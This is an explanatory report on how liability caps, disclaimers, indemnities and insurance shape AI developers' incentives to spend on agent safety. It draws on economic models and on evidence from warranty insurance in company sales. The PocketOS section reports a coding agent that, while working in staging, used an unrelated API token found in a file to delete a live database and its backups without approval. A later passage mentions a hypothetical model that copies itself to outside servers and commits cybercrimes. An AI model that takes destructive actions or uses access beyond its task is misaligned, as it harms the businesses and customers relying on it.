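# How contractual risk transfer changes developers' incentives to make AI agents safe

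## AI agents, their makers and the contracts that move risk

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or placing orders, often with nobody checking each step. Businesses buy agents under contracts that help settle who pays when an agent does damage. Using a contract to shift such losses to another party is called contractual risk transfer, and builders, landlords and software companies have long done it. The companies that build agents can make harmful behaviour less likely through training, testing and monitoring, but these cost money, and a company that has passed the losses to somebody else may see less reason to spend it.

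### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

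According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It then deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, apparently to clear the error. The deletion required an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete data. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the volume's backups too, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy.

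The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway restored the data on Sunday. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in touch. PocketOS and its customers therefore bore roughly two days of disruption and much manual work, while Railway bore the cost of the rescue. Crane did not estimate any of these losses in money. PocketOS had contacted lawyers by the time of the post, but neither Crane's account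 nor Railway's mentions a payment from anyone.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the sequence of events but differ on some of the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He also acknowledged that customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours on Railway's dashboard but not through the interface the agent used. Both writers had something at stake. Crane also published the agent's own written explanation of the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches the process that led to the action.

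The contract terms are less clear, because Crane did not say which plan PocketOS had with either supplier. Cursor's standard terms that week left users with all the risk of letting the agent run code without review, according to a summary by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. Crane did not say whether PocketOS had turned on the setting that allows this, but nobody approved the deletion, which suggests it had. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), customers must keep their own backups and Railway is not liable for lost data, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Railway's outline of its ordinary *Terms of Service* also lists caps on damages, without figures. If PocketOS was on terms like these, it could not pass most of the loss on to its suppliers.

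### Who controls what

The PocketOS case involves four kinds of party that recur wherever businesses use agents. A model provider trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it. An agent vendor sells a working agent, which may run on the vendor's own model or a provider's. This report calls either of them a "developer" where the difference does not matter. The deployer is the business that buys the agent and uses it. A third party is anyone the agent harms who has no contract with its developer.

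| Party | In the PocketOS case | Safety measures it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Training the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step; testing it before release; monitoring its use |
| Agent vendor | Anysphere | The standing instructions to the model; which commands the agent can run; when it must wait for approval |
| Deployer | PocketOS | Which systems and passwords the agent can reach; independent backups; whether a person reviews its actions |
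| Third party | The rental businesses and the people renting cars | Almost none |

One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. Railway fits none of them, because it supplied a system that the agent acted on. But it controlled two of the safeguards that mattered most that Friday, which were what a token allowed its holder to do and whether a deletion could be undone.

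The loss probably would not have happened if the model had asked first, Cursor had blocked the command, PocketOS had kept the token out of reach, or Railway had delayed the deletion. Cursor did have a written rule against destructive commands, but Crane complained that such a rule is only text that a model may fail to follow, so something outside the model has to enforce it. A deployer that secures its passwords protects itself and its own customers, while a model provider that trains a model to stop before deleting things protects every deployer that uses it. That wider protection is a large part of why the provider's incentive to do this training matters.

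### Four ways to move a loss

If a contract doesn't say who pays for a loss, the general law decides, and a customer with a faulty product could sue for negligence or for breach of the warranties that the law implies in a sale. Contracts change this mainly through disclaimers, liability caps, indemnities and insurance. The sample wording below comes mostly from Cursor's current terms, which date from after the PocketOS deletion. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) records that Anysphere revised them in August 2026, mainly to send disputes to courts in Texas instead of arbitration.

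A disclaimer is a statement that a party does not promise something or will not answer for it. Cursor's *Terms of Service* contain a standard one: "The service and suggestions are provided 'as is'", where "suggestions" covers whatever the agent produces. A disclaimer moves risk from the developer to the customer, who has no broken promise to sue over. The disclaimer in Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, which is for business customers, also covers the firms that supply Anysphere's AI models, so the customer gives up warranties from a model provider it may never have dealt with.

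A liability cap sets the most that one party can recover from the other. Under the *Terms of Service*, Anysphere's total liability "is limited to the greater of" the customer's last six months of fees and $100. If a deployer pays $100 a month and an agent causes it a $40,000 loss for which the developer would otherwise be liable, the developer owes at most $600 and the deployer bears at least $39,400. If the loss were $400,000, the developer would still owe at most $600. A cap therefore leaves the developer liable for losses up to a fixed amount and moves the rest to the deployer, so the developer's liability stops growing once losses reach the cap.

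An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses or legal claims. It moves risk to the party that gives it, so an indemnity in a contract can work against the customer as well as in its favor. In its business agreement, Anysphere takes on risk by promising to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless Customer" if somebody claims that the product infringes their intellectual property. The customer promises in the same agreement to cover Anysphere against outside claims that arise from use in breach of the contract, which moves that risk from the developer to the customer.

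Insurance moves a loss to another company in return for a premium. A simplified insuring clause might read: "The insurer will pay losses caused by the insured's AI agent, above the retention and up to the policy limit." The retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured bears before the insurer pays. The effect on the developer depends on who buys the policy. A developer's liability insurance covers the liability that the law and its contracts leave with the developer. A deployer's policy protects the deployer and changes little for the developer, unless the insurer uses its right of subrogation, which lets it sue whoever caused the loss after it has paid the claim. Even then, the insurer generally has no better claim than the deployer had, so a liability cap in the deployer's contract with the developer limits the insurer too. In company sales, warranty insurance, which pays when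 a seller's statements about the business prove false, has largely replaced the seller's own liability.

A deployer may also believe that it has transferred a loss when it has not. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, uses PocketOS as the example. Cyber insurance policies tend to assume an intruder, so they may not apply when an agent deletes its own company's records with a valid password. It is not known whether PocketOS had such a policy. Salangsang also treats the PocketOS backups as lost, although Railway's recovery had shown months earlier that they were not.

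### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The term comes from insurance, but moral hazard can arise without an insurer. When a loss exceeds $600, a vendor whose liability is capped at that amount is in much the same position as a vendor whose insurance pays everything above it. The capped vendor's position is easier in one respect, because it pays no premium that an insurer could raise after a bad year.

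The same tendency affects deployers. If Anysphere had promised to pay for every database its agent deleted, PocketOS would have had less reason to keep independent backups or to watch where it stored its passwords. A vendor can therefore argue in good faith for leaving part of the loss with the customer. But where the developer and the deployer can both prevent an accident, simply dividing the loss between them leaves each facing less than the whole of it, a problem that no contract removes entirely.

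Adverse selection is the tendency of those who know they are riskier to buy more insurance. A deployer that lets agents run overnight with full access to its systems has more to gain from a policy than one that reviews every command, but the insurer may not be able to tell them apart. If the insurer charges both the same price, the careful firm may decide the policy isn't worth it and drop out. The remaining customers are then riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise the price. In a bad case, this continues until the only firms still buying are those that no insurer wants to cover.

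Insured firms can have more losses than uninsured ones either because insurance made them careless (moral hazard) or because they were already careless and bought insurance for that reason (adverse selection). Comparing claims alone cannot separate the two, so it cannot show whether transferring losses in other industries changes how much care people take.

### Losses to customers and losses to everyone else

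A contract binds the parties that sign it. Anysphere and PocketOS could agree in advance how to divide PocketOS's own losses. A customer that dislikes the division can, in principle, ask for a higher liability cap or a lower price, or go elsewhere. A small business that clicks "accept" on standard terms has little bargaining power, but it can read the terms and take precautions accordingly.

The rental businesses had contracts with PocketOS, but none covering the deletion with Anysphere or Anthropic. The people waiting for cars were a step further removed. Cursor's terms could not take away a legal claim belonging to any of them. Such a claim might still fail, because courts are often reluctant to make a company pay a stranger for purely financial harm. They are more willing to do so when an agent's mistake injures someone or damages property. If such a claim succeeds, the cap in the customer's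 contract does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

A developer can use an indemnity to pass the cost of a third party's claim to the deployer. It can pay the third party and then recover the money from the deployer, or have the deployer take over the case from the start. This works only if the deployer has the money. A small company that causes a very large loss is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too few to pay for the harm, so its indemnity is worth little. This makes losses to third parties, who had nobody bargaining on their behalf, harder for a developer to shift than losses to customers.

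### The question for safety spending

Safety spending is what a developer spends to make harmful agent behaviour less likely or to reduce the losses it causes. Do developers spend less on safety when a contract moves those losses to someone else, and what would counteract that? Customers who know they carry the risk might pay less for an unreliable agent, and a developer with a bad record might lose business. An insurer might require precautions before selling a policy. A court or legislature might refuse to let the developer escape the loss.

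Railway's conduct gives some support to the idea that concern for reputation can provide part of the incentive that liability otherwise would. Its enterprise terms excluded liability for lost data, but within days it had recovered the database and extended the 48-hour undo period to the older interface that the agent had used. By then, Leib reported, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. Railway's chief executive said that the improvements under discussion with Crane had already been in development, so the publicity may only have sped some of them up. But Railway had already built the undo period for its dashboard and did not add it to the older interface until a customer's data loss became public. A failure that cost a deployer a few thousand dollars and attracted no publicity would have put far less pressure on the company to change anything.

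## How the share of a loss a developer bears sets its safety spending

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model of how much a company will spend to prevent accidents. The model fits an AI developer with little change. A company spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. If an accident causes a loss L, the expected cost to everyone together is x + p(x)L, which is the spending plus the average loss that remains. The efficient level of spending minimizes this total.

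A developer chooses its safety spending, x, to minimise x + p(x)B, where p(x) is the probability of a loss and B is the part of the loss it bears after its contracts shift the rest. It keeps spending until one more dollar would cut its expected payments by exactly a dollar, which happens when −p′(x)B = 1, where p′(x) is the slope of p(x). Efficient spending meets the same condition with the full loss, L, in place of B. If B is smaller than L, the developer spends less than the efficient amount because it counts only part of each loss it prevents. If B equals L, self-interest alone leads it to the efficient level, a result that Brown first showed in 1973, according to Shavell.

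### A $10 million failure

Suppose that a failure by an agent would cost $10 million and that a single customer bears whatever the developer does not. Suppose also that the probability of a failure during the contract is p(x) = 0.1 exp(−x/$200,000), where x is the developer's safety spending and exp is the exponential function. With no safety spending the probability is 10%, and every additional $139,000 or so halves it. The figures are invented for illustration.

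On this curve, the developer stops spending when the probability falls to $200,000/B. That happens at x = $200,000 × ln(B/$2 million), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Developer bears | Safety spending | Probability of failure | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (no cap) | $322,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $522,000 |
| $5 million | $183,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $583,000 |
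| $3 million | $81,000 | 6.7% | $667,000 | $748,000 |
| $2 million or less | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A developer's safety spending falls to zero well before its liability does. The first dollar spent lowers the probability of a failure by one in two million. That reduces total expected losses by $5, but a developer that bears only $2 million of the loss saves just $1, which only recovers the dollar it spent, so it has nothing to gain by spending on safety.

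The $3 million cap lowers the developer's expected costs from $522,000 to $281,000, a saving of $241,000. It raises the customer's expected loss from zero to $467,000. Even if the developer passed on its entire saving as a discount, the customer would be $226,000 worse off, so a customer who understood this would refuse the cap at any discount the developer could afford.

Because real losses vary in size, a cap reduces care by more than the average loss suggests. Suppose half of all failures cost $1 million and half cost $19 million, so the average is still $10 million. Under a $3 million cap, the developer pays $1 million for a small failure and $3 million for a large one. It pays $2 million on average, so it spends nothing on safety. Shavell makes the general point that legal doctrines capping damages lower expected liability below expected harm and so lead to too little care.

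B also shrinks when customers with good claims fail to collect. If only one in five collects, a developer with no cap expects to pay $2 million per failure and again spends nothing on safety. In principle, a court could correct for this by awarding five times the loss in successful cases, which is Shavell's argument for punitive damages when injurers often escape liability. A liability cap would usually prevent such an award.

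### Insurance with and without a view of care

Now suppose the developer has no cap and buys insurance that covers the whole $10 million. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, safety spending brings the developer no benefit, so it spends nothing. The probability of a failure goes back to 10%, and an insurer has to charge $1 million to break even.

If the insurer can see how much care the developer takes, it can charge a premium of p(x) × $10 million. The developer then minimises x + p(x)L, as efficiency requires, by spending $322,000 on safety and paying a premium of $200,000. Its costs are $478,000 lower than with an insurer that cannot see its care, so it has good reason to let the insurer monitor it. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analysed the two cases separately, and the contrast between them recurs throughout the later literature.

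An insurer that cannot observe care can use a cruder remedy and cover only part of the loss. According to Shavell, policyholders will prefer this to full cover, which would remove their reason to be careful and so make them pay a careless firm's premium. The uninsured part, such as a retention, works like B in the original formula and preserves some of the incentive to be careful.

Insurers can observe some precautions more easily than others. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) distinguishes physical safety devices, which an insurer can often verify cheaply, from behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators. For an AI agent, a vendor's required approval step before a deletion seems more like a safety device, while the quality of the model provider's alignment training seems more like that of operator training. If so, an insurer could more easily reward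 the agent vendor's precautions than the model provider's.

The same paper mentions that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken the deterrent effect of liability. Shavell's later survey argues against such government interference, even where insurers cannot observe how careful the insured is. If a developer is fully liable and able to pay, its victims are fully compensated whether or not it is insured, and it pays for carelessness through a higher premium. This argument does not support a liability cap, because a cap leaves the customer with any loss above it.

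### When customers pay for safety

If customers pay more for safer agents, this restores some of the incentive that a cap removes. Suppose customers can see, and will pay for, a fraction t of the difference in safety between agents. A customer's expected uncovered loss is p(x)(L − B), so a developer with a riskier agent must lower its price by t times the extra expected uncovered loss. The developer therefore minimises x + p(x)B + t × p(x)(L − B), as if it bore B + t(L − B) of the loss itself.

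With a $1 million cap, the developer in the example spends nothing on safety if safety doesn't affect its price. If customers see half of the safety difference, the developer acts as if it bore $5.5 million of the loss. It then spends about $202,000, the probability of a failure is 3.6%, and the total expected cost is $566,000, not far above the minimum of $522,000. If customers see the whole difference, the cap has no effect on safety spending. If they see less than a ninth of it, the developer acts as if it bore less than $2 million and still spends nothing.

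The value of t depends on how well customers can distinguish one developer's risk from its rivals'. It can be zero even if customers know how risky agents are in general. In Shavell's version of this case, customers know the average risk but cannot tell firms apart. A firm that took more care could not charge more for it, so no firm takes any, and customers correctly expect none.

Such customers could insist that the developer accept liability. In the example, a developer that bears the whole loss has to charge $522,000 more than it would if it had no liability and spent nothing on safety. Without that protection, a customer's expected loss is $1 million, so the protection is worth buying. But a customer who thinks failures are half as likely as they are expects to lose only $500,000 and turns it down. Shavell argues more generally that customers who underestimate a risk tend to see a strong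 warranty as overpriced.

Low liability caps may therefore mean that customers underestimate the risk, or that the model omits something important, most obviously the customer's own care. If full compensation made customers careless, the developer would have to charge more to cover the extra failures. Shavell's solution is to deny compensation to victims who did not take reasonable care, which gives both sides a reason to be careful. A contract could do the same by making the developer's liability depend on the customer's precautions, provided someone can check them afterwards.

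Later work has complicated the link between price and safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, reviews this literature and applies it to AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so probably has a commercial interest in the case for insurance, although the company did not fund the research. Trout finds that the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further the firm's care tends to fall below the efficient level. A firm's reputation can often make up for missing information, but less so when there are many competitors or their products are hard to tell apart. However, firms that sell close substitutes can also take customers from each other by being safer, and in some models they spend more on safety than is efficient.

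This helps little when the loss falls on people who are not buying the agent. A deployer will pay to avoid its own losses, but it has no financial reason to pay to avoid a third party's unless it expects to be held responsible. So t applies only to losses customers would bear. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million loss falls on third parties who cannot recover it from anyone, and the developer bears $1 million of the customer's remaining $4 million. With t at one half, the developer acts as if it bore $2.5 million. It spends about $45,000 on safety, and the probability of a failure is 8%. If the entire loss fell on such third parties, the developer would spend nothing, however much its customers could see.

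If the third parties can sue the developer successfully, B includes what they recover. If they can sue only the deployer, the deployer bears their losses and may pay less for a risky agent, which puts some of the pressure back on the developer. If they can sue neither, the developer in the model has no financial reason to take care. Some losses involve no customer, so no buyer's willingness to pay could have encouraged more care. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

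### One safety investment, many customers

Now suppose the same safety spending protects N customers instead of one, each with the same accident curve and the same $10 million at stake. The developer minimises x + N × p(x)B, so it stops spending when the probability of a failure for each customer reaches $200,000/(N × B). The efficient probability is $200,000/(N × L). N cancels in the ratio of the two, so failures are L/B times as likely as they should be however many customers there are, as long as the developer spends anything on safety.

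With 100 customers and a $1 million cap, the developer spends $782,000 on safety, and each customer faces a 0.2% chance of a failure. The efficient amount is $1.24 million, which would lower that chance to 0.02%. With 10,000 customers, the developer spends $1.7 million, or 79% of the efficient amount, but failures are still ten times as likely as they would be with efficient spending. A safety budget can therefore be close to the efficient amount while the accident rate is far too high. The total cost of the shortfall is about $1.3 million in both cases.

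Scale helps in one respect, because having more customers lowers the loss per customer that a developer must bear before it spends anything on safety. A developer with one customer spends nothing if it bears $2 million or less, but with 100 customers the threshold falls to $20,000 per customer. A very low cap can still leave a developer below the threshold. Cursor's cap is $600 for a customer paying $100 a month. If each such customer had $40,000 at stake, and price and reputation played no part, a vendor facing the same curve would spend nothing until it had more than about 3,300 of them. Above that number, failures would be about 67 times as likely as is efficient.

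Spreading customers among more developers also reduces safety, even without caps. If four developers have 25 customers each and bear every loss in full, each spends about $966,000, and the probability of a failure is 0.08% instead of 0.02%. Each developer must pay for its own safety work but can spread the cost over only a quarter of the customers. Trout reports that Daughety and Reinganum found the same effect when safety research is a fixed cost that comes before sales, because more competition leaves each firm with fewer sales to justify it.

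In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that bears no accident costs and earns its return through access fees. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because the fees do not capture all the benefit to the firms that use its AI model.

A shared model can also fail for many customers at once. A hundred claims of $1 million each would total $100 million, which a young agent vendor may not have.

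### Assets as a cap

A judgment-proof company can lose no more than its assets, even if its contracts set no cap on liability. In an example from Shavell's 1986 paper, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000. The paper also describes a utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the model, a developer with $3 million in assets and no contractual cap spends $81,000 on safety, the same as one with a $3 million cap.

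Unlike a contractual cap, a shortage of assets affects every victim, since they all have to share whatever the developer has left. Large companies can be judgment-proof too, but Trout notes that for a firm with considerable assets this matters only for large catastrophes.

Victims cannot claim money that a developer has already spent on safety, so a developer that might go bankrupt does not bear the full cost of its precautions. Shavell therefore replaces the developer's assets y with y − x, and the developer minimises x + p(x)(y − x). With $3 million in assets, the developer in the example then spends about $88,000 instead of $81,000. In theory, a company could spend too much on care as a result, but the effect is slight when accidents are unlikely.

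Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the insured person could not have paid for anyway. The proportions are the same for a developer with $3 million facing a $10 million loss. Its expected costs are $281,000 without insurance and $522,000 with full cover and a premium that tracks its care. The customer would benefit from the policy, but the developer would pay for it. A developer that dislikes risk might still buy cover if its assets were large enough, but one that cares only about average cost would not.

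A legal requirement to insure could change this, but its effect again depends on what the insurer can see. Full compulsory cover raises the developer's safety spending from $81,000 to $322,000 if the insurer observes care, but lowers it to zero if the insurer does not, because the developer no longer has even its own $3 million at risk. Shavell illustrates this with a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy and might then skip safety inspections it would have paid for while its own money was at stake. Shavell (2005) also points out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can keep out companies whose activity is worth the risk.

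All these figures are for strict liability, under which the developer pays whenever its agent causes a loss. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. This incentive is much stronger, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing. If courts required $322,000 of safety spending in the example, a developer would meet the standard as long as it had at least $3.7 million at stake. With less than that, it would be cheaper to be negligent and risk paying. So if the negligence rule worked perfectly, a cap of $4 million would not reduce safety spending, while a cap of $3 million would reduce it to $81,000. For the rule to work that well, a court would have to know the right level of care and observe what the developer did. Shavell notes that precautions a court cannot observe cannot be part of the standard, so the rule does nothing to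 encourage them.

### Which results depend on the curve

Several of these results hold for any curve on which each extra dollar of spending reduces risk by less than the one before. A developer that bears less of the loss never spends more, one with full cover at a flat premium spends nothing, and a premium that tracks risk restores the efficient level of spending. The formula for the effect of price, B + t(L − B), also holds for any such curve. The dollar figures and the L/B ratio come from the exponential curve.

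Tsoy uses a curve on which accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with research on how models' errors shrink as data grows. Tsoy applies it to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A simple curve of this type is p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x/$200,000). Like the exponential curve, it starts at 10%, and the first dollar has the same effect, but later dollars achieve less. Efficient spending is then $247,000, which leaves a 4.5% chance of a failure. A $3 million cap reduces spending to $45,000 and raises the probability to 8.2%. This makes failures 1.8 times as likely as at the efficient level, compared with 3.3 times on the exponential curve. With many customers, though, the total cost of the shortfall grows with the square root of their number, whereas on the exponential curve it stays constant.

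The $2 million threshold is the same on both curves because it depends only on the effect of the first dollar spent on safety. If a few cheap tests could catch most failures, even a developer with a very low liability cap would run them, but the cap would discourage later, more expensive work.

When a precaution is all-or-nothing, a liability cap may have no effect or may eliminate the precaution altogether. Suppose the only available measure costs $150,000 and cuts the probability of a $10 million loss from 10% to 5%. It prevents $500,000 of expected losses, so it is worth having. The developer will pay for it only if the developer bears more than $3 million of the loss. A $4 million cap therefore doesn't affect safety, but with a $2.9 million cap the developer won't take the precaution.

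Precautions can also reduce the size of a loss instead of its probability. An undo period like Railway's can reduce the loss when an agent deletes a database, without making the deletion less likely. A developer with a $3 million cap gains nothing from a measure that reduces a loss from $10 million to $4 million, because it pays $3 million either way. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, found that companies unable to pay in full may favor precautions that make accidents rarer over those that limit the harm, since victims bear part of the extra harm.

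## What warranty insurance did to sellers' care in company sales

In the model, a party takes less care to prevent a possible loss when its share of that loss drops from millions of dollars to a few hundred thousand. Sellers of private companies have seen their share drop by about that much. They were traditionally liable for errors in what they told the buyer, up to about a tenth of the price, but since about 2015 insurers have taken over most of that liability in many American deals. Sellers take care by finding out what is wrong with the business and disclosing it, so if the model applies, their disclosures should have become less accurate.

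### Why sellers stand behind their statements

The seller of a company knows far more about it than the buyer, although individual employees hold much of that knowledge and collecting it costs money. A buyer who suspects something is missing will offer less or walk away. To prevent this, the seller gives warranties, for example that the accounts are accurate and that no lawsuits are pending, and promises to indemnify the buyer if one of them proves false. Griffith (2020), in *Deal Insurance*, calls this liability "the engine driving the exchange of information in the deal", building on a 1984 account by the legal scholar Ronald Gilson.

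Griffith illustrates the process with a warranty that buyers began to request after the Harvey Weinstein scandal. It states that nobody has accused the company's employees of sexual harassment. In one 2018 merger agreement, the seller limited the warranty to allegations it knew of from the previous five years against senior vice presidents and above. A seller that agrees to such a warranty has to search its personnel records. It lists whatever it finds in a disclosure schedule, a separate document that sets out exceptions to the warranties. The buyer may lower its offer because of a listed allegation but cannot claim for it later, whereas a seller that leaves an allegation out is in breach. The seller therefore has a reason both to search and to report what it finds.

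Buyers also investigate the company themselves, a process known as due diligence. A Delaware judge observed in a 2007 case that a buyer with a good indemnity has less need to check. Griffith argues that a buyer without one cannot make up for it by checking more, because the buyer mostly works from documents that the seller supplies. If the seller is not liable, those documents are no more trustworthy than the statements they are supposed to confirm.

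The seller's indemnity usually has its own cap, a minimum loss below which the seller pays nothing (the "basket") and a deadline for claims, often 12 to 18 months after the sale. The parties may also put part of the price in escrow, an account from which a bank pays successful claims. In sales of publicly traded companies, the sellers' warranties normally end when the sale closes, since securities law already requires extensive disclosure. Buyers in those deals rarely use warranty insurance.

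### An insured sale, step by step

American insurers have offered warranty insurance since the 1990s, at first mainly to cover the difference when a buyer wanted a larger indemnity than the seller would give. It now often replaces the seller's indemnity. More than 90% of policies protect the buyer, although the seller may pay some or all of the premium.

Suppose a company sells for $100 million on the terms that practitioners described to Griffith as typical. During negotiations, the buyer arranges a policy with a limit of 10% of the price, or $10 million. The premium is about 3% of the limit, or $300,000. The retention is 1% of the price, or $1 million, and the parties split it equally, with the seller's $500,000 going into escrow. The insurer reviews the buyer's due diligence and excludes risks it considers poorly investigated. The policy also excludes any problem the buyer's team already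 knows about.

The buyer's first audit after the sale shows that the seller overstated its inventory, which costs the buyer $4 million. The buyer bears the first $500,000, the escrow account pays the next $500,000, and the insurer pays the remaining $3 million. Insurance has reduced the seller's share of the loss (B in the earlier model) to $500,000, from as much as $4 million under a traditional 10% indemnity.

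The insurer often takes on more than the seller would have. Policies can cover most warranties for three years and the most basic ones, such as ownership of the company, for six. They may also cover the amount a buyer overpaid because of an error. If a buyer paid 12 times annual earnings and an undisclosed problem reduces those earnings by $10 million, the buyer can argue that it overpaid by $120 million. Among contracts without insurance, 19% ruled out claims for lost value, compared with 10% of insured contracts.

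Insured contracts were also more likely than uninsured ones to contain a "materiality scrape" (78% versus 63%). Under this clause, the parties ignore the word "material" when they decide whether a warranty was false, how much the buyer lost, or both. The clause can turn trivial errors into breaches, and Griffith suspects that sellers accept this more readily "when an insurer is paying the bill".

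### How much risk left the seller

Griffith compared 544 acquisition agreements from 2012 to 2018, most of them from 2015 onward. Of these, 270 mentioned warranty insurance and 274 did not.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a seller indemnity | 83% | 82% |
| Median indemnity, as a share of the price | 1% | 10% |
| Mean indemnity, as a share of the price | 9% | 10% |
| Median escrow, as a share of the price | 1% | 6% |
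| Mean escrow, as a share of the price | 2% | 9% |
| Median basket, as a share of the indemnity | 50% | 19% |

An indemnity of 1% of the price is just enough to cover the usual retention, and the basket typically leaves half of that with the buyer. Griffith concludes that the seller in such a deal remains liable for only about 0.5% of the price.

But the change was less uniform than the medians suggest. About half of the insured deals had an indemnity of 1% or less, so the rest must have averaged around 18% for the overall mean to reach 9%. Some insured sellers evidently still had a lot to lose, so a simple comparison of insured and uninsured deals will tend to understate any effect that losing liability has on care.

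Sellers' exposure in insured deals now appears even smaller. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) covered more than 160 agreements from 2025 and the first half of 2026 and found a median indemnity cap of 0.3% of the price with insurance and 10% without. For a $100 million company, the cap would be $300,000 with insurance and $10 million without. *Study: Private Target Deal Terms* (Jenkins, 2026) summarizes data from SRS Acquiom, which provides services to parties in company sales. The seller's general warranties ended at closing in 57% of the insured deals that closed in 2025, compared with 11% of uninsured deals. Most insured sellers therefore owed nothing under those warranties for honest mistakes discovered later.

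Estimates of how many private sales use the insurance vary with the sample. Seyfarth found it in 62% of its latest deals, up from 53% a year earlier. The American Bar Association's 2025 study put the figure at 63%, according to the law firm Goulston & Storrs. The association's 2017 figure was 29%, according to an article on the legal commentary site JD Supra. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) reports that SRS Acquiom identified insurance in only about 46% of its deals. Where parties use warranty insurance, it has replaced most of the seller's liability, but a large minority of private sales, and perhaps half, still rely on the seller.

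Insured sellers also keep some reasons to be honest. Seyfarth found that 95% of insured deals, and 88% of uninsured ones, made an exception for fraud, which typically leaves a seller that lies liable beyond the cap. A buyer that discovers a false warranty before closing can often refuse to complete the purchase. Insurance mainly removes the seller's reason to look for problems that nobody has noticed yet.

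### What practitioners described

In the summer of 2018, Griffith surveyed 92 people who worked with warranty insurance, including 32 brokers, 29 insurers and 16 lawyers who advised on deals. Of those who answered the question, 89% thought insurance changed the underlying transaction. A private equity manager, whose fund buys companies to resell them, believed sellers had become "less discerning on disclosure schedules". An insurer reported that parties were doing less due diligence, and several other respondents said negotiations over warranties were shorter or less aggressive.

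Some practitioners saw no loss of care. One broker agreed that the parties spent much less time negotiating but said they were "still thorough in the diligence and disclosure process". A deal lawyer thought insurance produced more robust warranties and slowed deals down.

Griffith distributed the survey through personal contacts and a conference mailing list, and acknowledges that the sample was not random. About two-thirds of the respondents sold or arranged the insurance, which gives their reports of declining care some weight because such reports do not help to sell policies. But none of the groups surveyed consisted of sellers, and the private equity managers were nearly always on the buying side. Less negotiation also does not necessarily mean less care. Much of the argument over warranties is about who will pay if they are wrong, and once an insurer is paying, the parties can drop that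 argument without making the warranties less accurate.

Cable's *Comment on Griffith’s Deal Insurance*, based on 18 interviews, 11 of them with brokers and underwriters, was more reassuring. Cable found that the insurance caused little disruption because insurers relied on the parties and their lawyers to negotiate warranties and investigate the business much as before. But Cable was studying whether insurance professionals were displacing lawyers and did not measure the accuracy of disclosures, so the parties could have been following the same steps with less effort.

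### What the contracts can show about care

Warranties took up 24% of the words in insured contracts and 22% in uninsured ones, although Griffith had expected less careful parties to write shorter warranties. The insured contracts were also slightly longer overall, averaging 45,000 words against 41,000.

Griffith then looked at knowledge qualifiers, which limit a warranty to what certain people at the company know. A seller that wants to avoid a search has reason to ask for more of them. Across seven standard warranties, qualifiers appeared 71% of the time in insured deals and 66% in uninsured ones. The gap was wider for the intellectual property warranty (89% against 76%), but the financial statements warranty had a qualifier less often in insured deals (22% against 28%). Griffith saw no strong evidence of moral hazard in either measure.

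Neither measure could have shown much about how carefully sellers checked their warranties. Two sellers can sign the same warranty that no lawsuits are pending even if only one of them asked its departments first. Sellers list what they find in a disclosure schedule, which companies do not have to file publicly, so Griffith's word counts cover the warranties but not most of the information that sellers produced to support them.

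Insurance could make warranties longer while making sellers less careful. A seller that will not have to pay has less reason to resist a broad warranty, and the buyer wants one because the policy covers whatever the contract promises. Consistent with this explanation, all the insured contracts contained a warranty that the company had no undisclosed liabilities, compared with 83% of the uninsured ones. The warranty also appeared without either of the two common qualifications more often in insured contracts (24%) than in uninsured ones (16%).

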